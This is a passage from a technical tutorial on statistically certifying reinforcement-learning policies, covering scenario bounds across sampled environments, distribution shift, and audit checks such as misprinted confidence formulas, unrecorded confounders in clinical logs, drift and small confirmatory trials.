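*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) extends the approach to problems with too many states to list in a table. Its bound depends on the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension instead of the number of states. Roughly, this dimension is the number of times a new run can reveal an error in the value function that earlier runs did not. The analysis assumes that any state reachable in the worst case is also reachable in training.

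This assumption excludes support shift but allows rare states. The dimension measures errors under the training distribution, where an error in the room behind the 60 forks has almost no weight. The objection to the chi-square bound therefore also applies to a bound that depends on this dimension alone.

Exploration is harder with several agents because each combination of their actions can have different results. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret can again grow in proportion to $K$ under support shift. Even without support shift, regret can be at least of order $\sqrt{K\prod_i A_i}$, where $A_i$ is the number of actions of agent $i$. For three robots with five actions each, the product is 125.

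*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) studies this problem with linear models, including learning from interaction. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) proves that regret grows more slowly than $K$ for several classes of games if training covers the features that matter in the worst case well enough. The bound depends explicitly on a constant $C_0$ for the mismatch between training and the worst case, so a quantity much like the visitation ratio remains.

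### From low regret to a certificate

Regret is summed over all the policies that the learner used, but the robot's owner deploys only one. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a useless last policy adds at most 1 to the regret, so a learner can have a regret of 500 over 10,000 runs and still end with a useless policy.

The usual way to convert regret into a performance guarantee is to draw one of the $K$ policies at random before each run. The expected shortfall of this mixture is the regret divided by $K$. Someone who draws once and keeps that policy may have a much larger shortfall. If the average is 0.01, up to a tenth of the policies could fall short by 0.1 or more. He et al. prove their sample bound for the mixture but use the last policy in their Frozen Lake comparison. *ORVIT* returns one policy drawn at random.

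Even a bound on the deployed policy's shortfall would not be a certificate because, as in offline learning, the best robust value, the constants and usually $C$ are unknown. The learner's value estimates are not certificates either, because the exploration bonus makes them upper bounds rather than the lower bounds a certificate requires.

To get a certificate, the analyst stops learning, fixes one policy and collects a planned number of new runs with it. She then computes the robust value as before, using both the statistical and the deployment radius. If 200 new runs of the delivery robot gave the same counts as the original log, the certified value would again be 0.635 for a TV radius of 0.05. The average return of the new runs would be higher, but it would apply only to present conditions.

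She can also include the exploratory runs if she uses intervals that are valid at every count. These runs may be her only data on states that the final policy rarely visits under present conditions. In the building with the 60 forks, the certified value under a chi-square radius of 1 stays at 0 until the robot has seen the room, because the data are consistent with either door being the worthless one.

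## Certifying performance across many unknown environments

A deployment radius allows for every change within its limit, however unlikely. For a drone that flies in different weather each day, or a robot that moves to a new building each month, it may be more realistic to treat each environment as a random draw from a population. The analyst can then sample some environments, record trajectories in each, and certify how the policy will perform in most of the others.

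### Two layers of uncertainty

The analyst has seen only a sample of environments, and only trajectories from each, so she doesn't know the population or any sampled environment exactly. The violation risk of a certified value $c$ is the probability that a new environment gives performance below $c$. Because the analyst has to bound this risk from samples, the bound comes with a separate confidence level. For example, a violation risk of at most 0.02 at 99% confidence means that up to 2 in 100 new environments may give performance below $c$, and there is at most a 1% chance that unusual samples made the stated risk too low.

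More runs in the same environments cannot make up for having too few environments. An analyst learns little more about other buildings from a million runs in one building than from a thousand.

The analyst can't ignore the uncertainty within each environment either. Suppose the robot's success rate is 0.74 in every building, and the manager requires 0.75. If she makes 100 runs in each building and treats the observed rates as exact, about 45% of the buildings will seem to meet the requirement, although none does.

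### The scenario bound

Suppose first that the analyst knows the policy's exact performance in each of $N$ independently sampled environments and certifies the lowest value, $c$. Control engineers call this kind of reasoning the scenario approach. Each sampled environment is a scenario that adds the constraint that $c$ may not exceed the policy's performance there, and the analyst picks the largest $c$ that satisfies all the constraints.

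The violation risk of this value can exceed $\varepsilon$ only if none of the $N$ environments came from the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population. That happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this equal to the permitted error $\eta$ gives

$$\varepsilon = 1 - \eta^{1/N} .$$

For 300 environments and 99% confidence, $\varepsilon = 1 - 0.01^{1/300}$, or about 0.0152. At the same confidence, a violation risk of 1% requires 459 environments, and a risk of 0.1% requires 4,603. The bound holds for any distribution of environments and for environments of any size, but the policy must not depend on the environments used to certify it.

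The bound of 0.0152 holds in 99% of such studies, but the average risk over many studies is much lower. The next environment is equally likely to take any rank among the 301, so it is the worst of them with probability 1/301, about 0.0033. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) explains that scenario theory bounds both the distribution of the violation risk and its expected value.

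*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that a guarantee with any violation risk can be undesirable in safety-critical uses, and points to methods that bound how fast performance can change between environments. Suppose buildings differ only in how wet the floor is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and engineers know that the success probability changes by at most 0.05 when wetness changes by 0.1. If they test at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, every building is within 0.05 of a tested level. The success probability in every building, without exception, is then at most 0.025 below the lowest tested one. However, this method requires knowing the limit on how fast performance changes, and six varying quantities with 11 levels each would need about 1.8 million tests.

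### Discarding the worst environments

One terrible environment in the sample can make the lowest performance too low to be useful. The analyst can discard the worst $k$ environments and certify the lowest performance among the rest, at the price of a higher violation risk. The new value has a risk above $\varepsilon$ only if at most $k$ of the $N$ environments came from the worst fraction $\varepsilon$, so the bound solves

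$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} = \eta .$$

Return to the chain of buildings in which the robot succeeds with probability 0.81 on nine floors in ten and 0.49 on the slippery tenth. Suppose 30 of 300 sampled buildings are slippery. At 99% confidence the choices are:

| Environments discarded | Certified value | Bound on violation risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.015 |
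| 2 | 0.49 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.066 |
| 30 | 0.81 | 0.147 |

Discarding 10 buildings makes the certificate worse here because 20 slippery ones remain. Discarding all 30 slippery buildings raises the value to 0.81 with a risk of at most 14.7%, while the true risk is 10%.

The analyst has to choose $k$ before she sees the results, or divide $\eta$ among all the values of $k$ she considers. She can also fix the required performance in advance, say at 0.75, and count how many buildings miss it. The same formula then applies to whatever count she finds, because the formula is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on a proportion.

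### When each environment is known only from trajectories

In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer and colleagues replace the policy's exact performance in each environment with a certified value. They build an interval MDP from each environment's trajectories and compute the policy's robust value on it. This value exceeds the policy's true performance in that environment with probability at most $\delta$.

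If all the lower bounds are valid, the lowest one is no higher than the lowest true performance, and the scenario bound applies. But with 300 environments and $\delta = 0.0001$, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 3%, which already exceeds the 1% the paper allows for the whole certificate.

Their theorem therefore tolerates a few wrong values. If at most $m$ are wrong, then at most $m$ sampled environments perform below the lowest certified value. The certificate can fail because more than $m$ values are wrong, or because at most $m$ environments came from the worst fraction $\varepsilon$. Adding the two probabilities gives the equation for $\varepsilon$, here slightly rearranged:

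$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\delta^i(1-\delta)^{N-i} \;+\; \sum_{i=0}^{m} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \;=\; \eta .$$

For $N = 300$, $\delta = 0.0001$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the solutions are:

| Wrong values tolerated | Chance of more than that | Bound on violation risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | no solution |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.0221 |
| 2 | 0.0004% | 0.0277 |

Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks, mostly with 300 verification environments and up to a million trajectories in each. For the drone, the true worst performance was 0.7110 and the certified value was 0.7100, so estimating the environments from trajectories lowered the certified value by only 0.001. The reported risk bound was 0.027, close to the bound for tolerating two wrong values. Tolerating only one would have given 0.022 from the same data.

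The observed risk was 0.003, close to the average of 0.0033 for exactly known environments, so the gap between 0.003 and 0.027 comes mostly from requiring 99% confidence. The number of trajectories needed is a more serious limitation, because a million runs in each of 300 environments are feasible only in a simulator.

### Wrong values hardly matter

A more direct argument gives a better bound. An environment from the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ can go unnoticed only if its own certified value is wrong, which has probability at most $\delta$. Each sampled environment therefore reveals a problem with probability at least $(1-\delta)\varepsilon$, and all $N$ miss it with probability at most $(1-(1-\delta)\varepsilon)^N$. Setting this equal to $\eta$ gives

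$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\eta^{1/N}}{1-\delta} .$$

For the drone, the risk bound is again 0.0152, the same to four decimals as when all 300 performances are known. $\delta$ needn't be tiny. Raising the permitted error per environment from 0.01% to 5% increases the risk bound only to 0.0160 and narrows every interval. With discarding, the analyst also divides the bound for known performances by $1-\delta$.

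The argument requires trajectories that are independent across environments and an error probability of at most $\delta$ in every environment, especially the bad ones. It fails if the interval method is always wrong in one kind of environment. For example, if the software assumes that every lift works with some small positive probability, it may overestimate the policy's performance in every building whose lift is out of service, and sampling more such buildings would not reveal the error.

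### Certifying from returns

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, which Schnitzer and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, does not use interval MDPs. Its environments, called tasks, can differ in goals, rewards and transition probabilities, and can have continuous states. The analyst runs the policy several times in each task and uses the returns to compute a lower bound on its performance there, for example with the Clopper–Pearson method for success rates.

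She fixes a required performance $B$ in advance and counts the tasks whose lower bound is below it. If $k$ of the $n$ tasks have such a bound, and at most $m$ of the other bounds are wrong, then true performance is below $B$ on at most $k+m$ tasks. The theorem adds the two failure probabilities as before, with $k+m$ in place of $m$ in the second sum. It also divides $\eta$ by $n+1$ so the software may choose the best $m$ after seeing the data.

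The paper illustrates this with an agent that must survive five steps and slips at each with probability $p$, so it succeeds with probability $(1-p)^5$. Each task has its own $p$. With 250 tasks, 1,000 runs in each and 99% confidence, the certified share of tasks that meet the requirement was close to the true share across the range of possible requirements. In a single task with $p = 0.02$, the agent succeeds with probability 0.904. If 904 of 1,000 runs succeed, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound with a permitted error of 0.0001 is about 0.865, which is about 0.039 below the true probability.

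However, even if the lower bound of every sampled task is above $B$, the theorem can't certify that all new tasks will meet the requirement, and the largest share it can certify is smaller than necessary. The direct argument applies here too. Count a task as passing if its lower bound is above $B$. A task that performs below $B$ passes with probability at most $\delta$, so the analyst can take the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the share of tasks that fail and divide it by $1-\delta$ to bound the share that perform below $B$.

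| Tasks, all of which pass | Largest share the theorem can certify | Share from the direct argument |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 250 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

(Both columns use 99% confidence and the permitted error of 0.0001 per task from the paper's main experiments.)

The direct argument also avoids a gap in the published proof. That proof assumes that each bound above $B$ is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, but keeping only the tasks whose bounds are above $B$ makes the remaining bounds more likely to be wrong. For instance, if every task's true performance is just below $B$, all the bounds above $B$ are wrong. The gap has a negligible effect on the published numbers because the direct bound is tighter.

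A larger permitted error per task also helps here. At 5%, the lower bound for the agent with 904 successes rises from 0.865 to about 0.887, while the risk bound for 250 passing tasks rises from 1.8% to 1.9%.

### Results in continuous control

Schnitzer and colleagues trained neural-network policies for two simulated running robots, Cheetah and Walker, whose mass and size varied from task to task by a factor of up to 2.7 in either direction. In a third problem, Zones, a robot with a lidar sensor was given instructions such as to reach a purple zone while avoiding green and yellow ones. They certified each policy using amounts of data that ranged from 50 tasks with 100 runs each to 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each, and repeated every setting ten times.

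The true shares were estimated from ten million trajectories per problem for comparison. The reported certificates were always below these shares and were closest to them where most tasks met the requirement. More runs per task allowed higher requirements to be certified, and more tasks raised the share that could be certified. For numerical returns, the empirical Bernstein bound tended to be best with many runs and the DKW bound with few. A certificate took about a hundredth of a second to compute, since the calculation uses only the returns and does not depend on the size of the state space.

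The published curves show a certified share for every possible requirement, but the 99% confidence level applies to each requirement separately. A manager who picks the most attractive point after seeing the curve has no 99% guarantee for it. It is safer to fix the number of discarded tasks in advance and let the data determine the requirement.

These certificates bound average performance within a new environment. If a certificate gives a success probability of at least $c$ with a violation risk of at most $\varepsilon$, a single run in a new environment succeeds with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)c$. For the drone, this bound is 0.973 × 0.71, or about 0.69.

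The analyst can also certify a single run's chance of success directly by sampling many environments and running the policy once in each. In the chain of buildings, the success rate of these runs would be near 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.49, or about 0.78. Extra runs in the same building would not count as independent trials because they share its floor.

### Earlier methods that assumed known environments

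Kostas and colleagues derived guarantees for unseen tasks in 2021 but assumed exact knowledge of the policy's performance in each sampled task. Work in formal verification similarly assumed that the analyst can read off every transition probability of a sampled environment and solve it with a model checker. Some recent work still assumes this, including *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026), which runs a model checker such as Storm at each sampled parameter setting and fits a polynomial to the results to predict performance at other settings. The assumption is reasonable when the environments are the analyst's own simulations, but not when they are real days or buildings.

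Some methods also assumed that the user would know the environment when running the policy. A 2022 method by Badings and colleagues computes a separate optimal policy for each sampled environment. It certifies that a good enough policy exists for most new environments, which is weaker than a guarantee for any particular policy. To find that policy, the user has to know the new environment's parameters and solve that environment.

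Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, tested what happens when the parameters are hidden. They used 200 sampled environments and 99.999% confidence. For a drone in uniformly distributed wind, the results were:

| Method | Success probability in certificate | Bound on violation risk | Observed risk, wind unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
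| Separate policy for each wind condition | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.749 |
| One interval MDP around all samples | 0.065 | 1 | 0.013 |
| One policy for all samples | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.089 |

The first row's bound is the basic scenario bound, $1 - 0.00001^{1/200}$. It holds when the policy is computed for the wind it faces, where the observed risk was 0.003. However, a policy computed for one day's wind missed the certified value on three out of four other days.

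The second row comes from giving each transition an interval that spans its probabilities in all 200 environments. The adversary can then combine wind from the left at one position with wind from the right at the next, which would not happen on any real day. Nearly every sampled environment also sets the end of some interval, so those environments can't count as independent tests in the scenario bound, and the risk bound is useless.

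Rickard and colleagues proposed the method in the last row. It repeatedly finds the sampled environment in which the current policy does worst and adjusts the policy to do better there. Its risk bound is higher than 0.056 because it uses the same 200 environments to learn the policy and to certify it. The bound depends on how many of these environments determine the final result, since a policy tailored to many sampled environments may do worse in new ones. Learning took almost 24 hours, compared with 16 minutes for the first method.

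An analyst who can sample more environments doesn't need this correction. If she learns the policy from one set and certifies it on another 200, the bound is again 0.056 at the same confidence, although the lowest performance in the new set may be below 0.195.

### When the next environment comes from another population

If the robot moves to a different chain, in which half the buildings are slippery, a certified value of 0.75 fails half the time, whatever the original risk bound was. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) lists a new region, season or market among the common causes of such a change. A sample can also represent a narrower population than the analyst intended. Three hundred consecutive summer days provide little information about winter, and because neighbouring days have similar weather, they are not 300 independent draws even from summer.

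A certificate can become false because people act on it. Once a robot is certified, for example, managers may start sending it into buildings they used to consider too difficult. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) studies decisions that change the population to which they are applied.

If the change in the population is limited, the analyst can increase the risk bound to allow for it. When the total variation distance between the old and new populations is at most $\rho$, the violation risk rises by at most $\rho$. When the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance is at most $\rho$, a lemma in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) limits the increase to $\sqrt{\rho/2}$. With $\rho = 0.0122$, this raises a bound of 0.015 to 0.093. Applying the KL limit directly to the two possible outcomes, performance above or below $c$, gives a tighter bound of 0.038. Here $\rho$ limits changes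 in how common each environment is, while the deployment radii of the earlier sections limited changes to the transition probabilities within one environment.

Someone who knows how the mix of environments has changed can reweight the sampled ones to match. If half the new buildings are slippery but less than half of the sampled ones are, she gives the slippery ones in her sample more weight. Reweighting fails when the buildings themselves have changed, for instance because a new polish makes every floor behave differently.

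*Available Guardrails* (2026) shows the size of both problems for certified classifiers that may decline to answer. When questions outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the traffic, accuracy on the questions it answered fell to 0.753. Exact reweighting restored accuracy to 0.935, but the system then answered only 45.5% of the questions. When the relation between questions and correct answers changed instead, reweighting could not correct for it. After a 10% change, recalibrating on fresh data led the system to decline every question. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time with 2,000 checks.

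## Auditing a certificate

An auditor may receive a certified value as a single line, such as "The new treatment plan cures at least 85% of patients, with 95% confidence." She did not collect the data or write the software, but she must decide whether a hospital should rely on the number. The checks below start with the easiest.

| | Check | Symptom of trouble | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim | The report doesn't name the exact policy, the conditions or the error probability | Write the claim out in full and compare it with the intended use |
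| 2 | Usefulness | The bound is close to the worst possible value | Compare it with the requirement, the old policy and the estimate |
| 3 | Formulas | Intervals get narrower as the model grows | Recompute one interval by hand |
| 4 | Procedure | Certificates fail too often on simulated logs | Simulate logs from models whose true values are known |
| 5 | Recorded state | Earlier events predict outcomes even when the recorded state is the same | Compare outcomes by history |
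| 6 | Logged actions | People acted on information that the log omits | Compute the bound for increasing amounts of hidden influence |
| 7 | Stability | Early and late runs differ | Split the log by date and add a radius for drift |
| 8 | New runs | The policy succeeds less often than certified | Run a small trial |

For the first check, the auditor also asks how many policies the analyst tried, who decided when to stop collecting data, and whether the intervals account for random visit counts. If a certificate fails check 5, 6 or 7, more data of the same kind will not fix it.

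### Valid but useless bounds

The robot's Clopper–Pearson certificate of 0.717 is 87% of the estimated success probability, 0.82, so it is informative. By contrast, *Data-Driven Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes* (Mazumdar, Bujorianu and Wisniewski, 2025) certifies that its example system reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 0.93. This guarantees only a 7% chance of staying safe, while the actual chance without disturbances is 50%.

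Reports can hide a useless bound in several ways. They may give only the improvement over another method, describing a rise from 0.01 to 0.04 as "four times better". They may stress that the bound never failed in thousands of tests, which is also true of a bound of zero. Some state a theorem and then show the measured performance of a policy trained with settings for which the theorem gives no useful guarantee, as with the hand-set SPIBB thresholds. Readers also need the range of possible returns and the old policy's score to judge a certified return.

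The auditor can test the bound by certifying a policy she knows is bad. If its certified value is about as high as that of the policy under audit, the bound doesn't separate good policies from bad ones. She can also run the software on an empty log, which should give the worst possible value. Anything higher comes from an assumption, like the small constant that produced a certified value of 0.63 for the robot's lift without any data.

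### A formula that was printed wrongly

The published version of *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* shows why an auditor should recompute formulas. Suilen and colleagues first computed a Hoeffding half-width from the total permitted error $\gamma$, and then divided the half-width itself by the number of transitions $m$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2N}} \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\gamma)}{2N}} .$$

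The second formula divides the error probability among the transitions, as the union bound requires. It appears in the later arXiv version, where Suilen and colleagues acknowledge the mistake in a footnote. Both versions state the same containment guarantee below the formula.

Suppose the robot's route belongs to a building model with 1,000 uncertain transitions. With 200 visits and a permitted error of 5%, the correct half-width is 0.163, but the misprinted formula gives 0.0001. An auditor can spot the misprint without knowing the correct formula, because intervals should widen when more quantities are estimated at once. With the misprinted formula, the certificate nearly equals the estimated value and exceeds the robot's true performance in about 47% of logs.

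For the robot alone, which has four uncertain transitions, the same mistake makes only about 6% of certificates too high, because the adversary's freedom offsets most of its effect. Someone who tested the software only on a small example could easily miss the mistake.

### Testing the procedure where the truth is known

To test the whole procedure, the auditor picks a model and computes the policy's true value under it. She simulates a log from the model with the same number of runs, behaviour policy and stopping rule as the real log, then repeats everything the analyst did, including any choice among policies. She does this many times and counts how often the certified value exceeds the certified policy's true value.

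Suppose the reported upper bound on the error rate is 5%, but the real rate is 8%. The table shows how many simulated logs the auditor needs to detect the discrepancy.

| Simulated logs | Reject the promise at | Chance of rejecting if the error rate is 5% | Chance of rejecting if it is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 failures | 3% | 28% |
| 400 | 28 failures | 5% | 79% |
| 600 | 40 failures | 4% | 90% |

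A hundred simulated logs are usually too few to reveal the problem. Distinguishing a 6% error rate from a 5% one with 80% probability takes about 3,100 logs. If no certificate fails in 600 logs, the error rate on that model is probably below 0.5%, and the analyst could tighten the bound.

The test covers only the models that the auditor simulates, while the certificate is supposed to hold for every possible true model, so she should include difficult cases, such as rare transitions and states with few visits. She also can't confirm a very small error probability this way, because a failure rate of one in a million would take millions of logs to observe.

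A more serious limitation is that the simulator builds in the analyst's assumptions. If it draws each next state from the recorded state and action alone, the test cannot show whether real patients' next states also depend on anything else.

### When the recorded state omits something

Suppose an illness has two equally common types that doctors cannot tell apart. At each visit, drug X cures a type A patient with probability 0.9 and a type B patient with probability 0.1. For drug Y, these probabilities are swapped. The clinic tosses a coin to choose the drug at each visit, for up to three visits, and records only whether the patient is still ill. The analyst wants to certify the policy of giving X every time.

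At every visit in the log, X cures half of the patients who take it, because the coin tosses keep the two types equally common among those still ill. The estimated model therefore gives the policy a success probability of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. But three doses of X cure a type A patient with probability 0.999 and a type B patient with probability only 0.271, so the policy's true average success probability is 0.635.

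| Patients in the log | Certified value, 95% confidence | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.545 | 0.635 |
| 8,000 | 0.853 | 0.635 |
| Unlimited | 0.875 | 0.635 |

(The calculation uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, divides the error among the three visits and assumes that exactly half of the patients who took X recovered each time.)

The certificate is valid only while the log is small, and more records make it worse, as with a false pooling assumption. It would also pass the simulation test if the auditor simulated patients from the estimated model.

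The log contains evidence of the problem. If the recorded state were complete, a patient's first drug would not affect how well X works at the second visit. But X cures 18% of those who took X first and 82% of those who took Y first, or about 2 in 10 against 8 in 10 in the log of 80 patients. Once the analyst adds the earlier drugs to the state, the model gives the correct 0.635. Weighted returns would also have given the right answer on average, since they don't rely on the recorded state. A large disagreement between a model-based estimate and a direct one is therefore another warning sign.

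The history test works only if the log contains the relevant histories. If the clinic had always switched drugs after a failure, nobody would have taken X twice in a row. X would appear to cure 82% of the second-visit patients who received it, and the log would contain no evidence against that.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, ran a similar experiment on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status, estimated an MDP from 1,000 trajectories and computed its optimal policy. Importance sampling and the estimated model both overestimated this policy's performance. It performed poorly in the full simulator, according to *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021).

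Data preparation can also remove information that the recorded state needs. Hospital records are irregular, so researchers often average them over fixed intervals such as four hours. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, examined this in records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin. In more than 70% of cases where a nurse raised the dose in response to high glucose, the glucose reading and the dose change fell into the same interval, and the processed data made the reading look like a result of the dose change.

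They then trained policies on data from a diabetes simulator and tested them in the simulator. When the data were averaged over two or four hours, offline evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times the baseline for policies that only matched the baseline or fell below it. On unprocessed data, the predictions for the two main algorithms were reasonably accurate. These predictions were estimates, not certified lower bounds, but a confidence interval around them would have had the same bias. An auditor should therefore ask for the raw log and repeat the evaluation on it.

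### When unrecorded causes influenced the actions

The clinic in the example chose drugs by coin toss, but doctors usually choose treatments for reasons, some of which they don't record. *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* tests whether the 95% lower bound for a dosing policy in sepsis exceeds the doctors' average result. This comparison is valid only if the records include everything that affected both the doctors' doses and the patients' outcomes.

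*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows how badly off-policy evaluation can fail when an unrecorded trait influences both treatment and outcome. In its example, treatment has no effect. Half the patients have the trait, and only they do well. Suppose that, at each decision, doctors treat 59% of the patients with the trait and 41% of the others. After ten decisions, 97% of the patients who were always treated do well, against 3% of those never treated. Even with unlimited data, off-policy evaluation would therefore estimate that 97% of patients do well under constant treatment, when the true figure is 50%.

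An auditor cannot tell from the log alone how strong such an influence was, so a sensitivity analysis computes the worst case for a range of assumed strengths. Namkoong and colleagues measure the strength by a number $\Gamma$, the largest factor by which the odds of receiving one treatment rather than another may differ between two patients with identical records. A value of $\Gamma = 1$ means there is no hidden influence. The 59% and 41% above correspond to $\Gamma = 2$.

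For a single yes-or-no treatment, their bound has a simple form. Suppose doctors treat a share $e$ of similar patients, and a share $m$ of those treated recover. The value of treating everyone also depends on how the untreated patients would have responded. Their odds of recovery under treatment are at least $1/\Gamma$ times those of the treated patients, so

$$V \;\ge\; e\,m + (1-e)\,\frac{m}{m+\Gamma(1-m)} .$$

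With $e = 0.5$ and $m = 0.8$, the bounds are:

| $\Gamma$ | Lower bound | Naive bound, $m/\Gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

If the present policy succeeds 70% of the time, the new one remains better up to $\Gamma = 2.67$. The naive bound, which scales down every weighted return, would withdraw support at 1.14. This threshold, the design sensitivity, gives the auditor something to discuss with the doctors. Could unrecorded impressions have changed the odds of treatment by a factor of 2.67? (For a certificate, the analyst has to replace $e$ and $m$ with lower confidence bounds.)

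Namkoong and colleagues compared giving antibiotics at admission with withholding them on the sepsis simulator. Their method supported giving antibiotics for $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, and the naive method only for $\Gamma$ up to 1.75. They assume that hidden causes affect only one known decision, because the bounds become very wide when hidden causes may affect every decision. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) covers hidden causes that vary independently from step to step. Kallus and Zhou (2020) prove in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* that with more confounded data their estimates converge to the best possible bounds, but not to the policy's value.

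The auditor should also check that the bound never rises as the analyst allows more hidden influence. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports a sepsis test in which one estimator's worst-case value fell from 0.546 to 0.454 and then 0.381 as the allowed strength of that influence rose from 1 to 2 and then 4. Another estimator gave 0.386, 0.534 and 0.287 at the same strengths. Allowing more hidden influence cannot improve the true worst case, so the rise to 0.534 must be estimation error.

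A reassuring sensitivity analysis doesn't rule out other errors. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated a policy for preventing blood clots using records of 44,894 stroke patients. With a reward based on disability after three months and early deterioration, the policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). By a standard measure, only a very strong unrecorded cause could have accounted for this advantage. But the reward also reflected how ill patients were at the start. After Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from patients' initial condition, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29).

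This subtraction is a useful general test. Each patient starts in the same condition under either policy, so subtracting a prediction based only on that condition cannot change the true difference between two given policies. If the estimated difference changes a lot, the evaluation method is unreliable. Rhee's three-month comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subtraction, because the adjusted reward also dropped separate terms for death and good recovery. In the one-year comparison, which avoids this problem, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

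### When the dynamics drift

Suppose the robot's wheels wear down. Each step succeeds with probability 0.93 in the first 100 runs of its log and 0.87 in the next 100. The whole log looks like one from a robot whose steps always succeed with probability 0.90, and it might well give the usual certificate of 0.717. If the wear continues and the probability falls to 0.81, the robot will complete only 66% of its next 100 runs.

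A standard test on the first step, comparing the two halves of the log, would detect this change only about 30% of the time. A longer log would make the decline easier to see, but if the analyst pools all the runs without looking for a trend, the extra data only tightens the bound on past average performance.

Mazumdar and colleagues allow the transition probabilities to vary from run to run. They measure the variation by the Wasserstein distance, the least total cost of turning one distribution into another when moving probability costs its amount times the distance moved. An analyst can choose distances that make a shift to a neighbouring position cheaper than a shift across the building. They set the distance between any two different states to 1, which makes the Wasserstein distance equal to total variation. Their argument has four steps:

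1. Assume that the distributions in any two runs are within $\delta$ of each other.
2. Every run's distribution is then within $\delta$ of their average.
3. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the recorded frequencies from $N$ runs are within $\rho$ of that average, where, for $|X|$ states, $\rho = \frac{|X|}{2}\sqrt{\ln(2|X|/\beta)/(2N)}$.
4. The two radii add up, as with a deployment radius, so a ball of radius $\delta+\rho$ around the frequencies contains every model within $\delta$ of the average.

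Their example has 20 states. At each step before the last, the system enters an unsafe state with probability 0.3, reaches a goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise continues. With $\delta = 0.2$, the adversary can change these probabilities to 0.5 and 0.1, which raises the chance of ending in an unsafe state to 0.5/0.6, or 0.833. With 100,000 samples and $\beta = 0.05$, $\rho$ adds another 0.058.

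| Calculation | Radius | Bound on the unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model, no drift | 0 | 0.50 |
| Exact average, with drift | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Drift and sampling error, as published | 0.258 | 0.93 |
| The same with Weissman's inequality and a full division of the error | 0.210 | 0.85 |

The proof of the published radius has a gap because it divides the permitted error among the 20 successors but not among the estimates for ten states at ten time steps that the recursion combines. Dividing the error among those as well raises the bound from 0.93 to about 0.96. Weissman's inequality, which can also handle independent draws from varying distributions, lowers the bound to 0.85 even with the full division.

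Most of the remaining caution comes from $\delta$, which the analyst has to assume. If each run gives only one draw from a given state, a robot whose chance of success jumps at random between 0.8 and 1.0 produces the same kind of log as one with a steady 0.9. The auditor should ask where $\delta$ came from and whether the next run could differ from the past ones by more than $\delta$.

### A small trial

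The most direct check is to run the policy, but this rarely happens in medicine. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Three had tested their policy prospectively in people, two had used a simulated environment, and 45 had relied entirely on historical data.

A trial that checks a certificate can be much smaller than the log used to compute it. Suppose the clinic gives drug X at every visit to 40 new patients and rejects the certificate of 0.853 if 29 or fewer recover. If the certificate is right, the clinic rejects it at most about 3% of the time. At the true cure rate of 0.635, the clinic rejects it about 91% of the time. The trial would therefore probably reveal the error, which the 8,000 recorded patients made worse.
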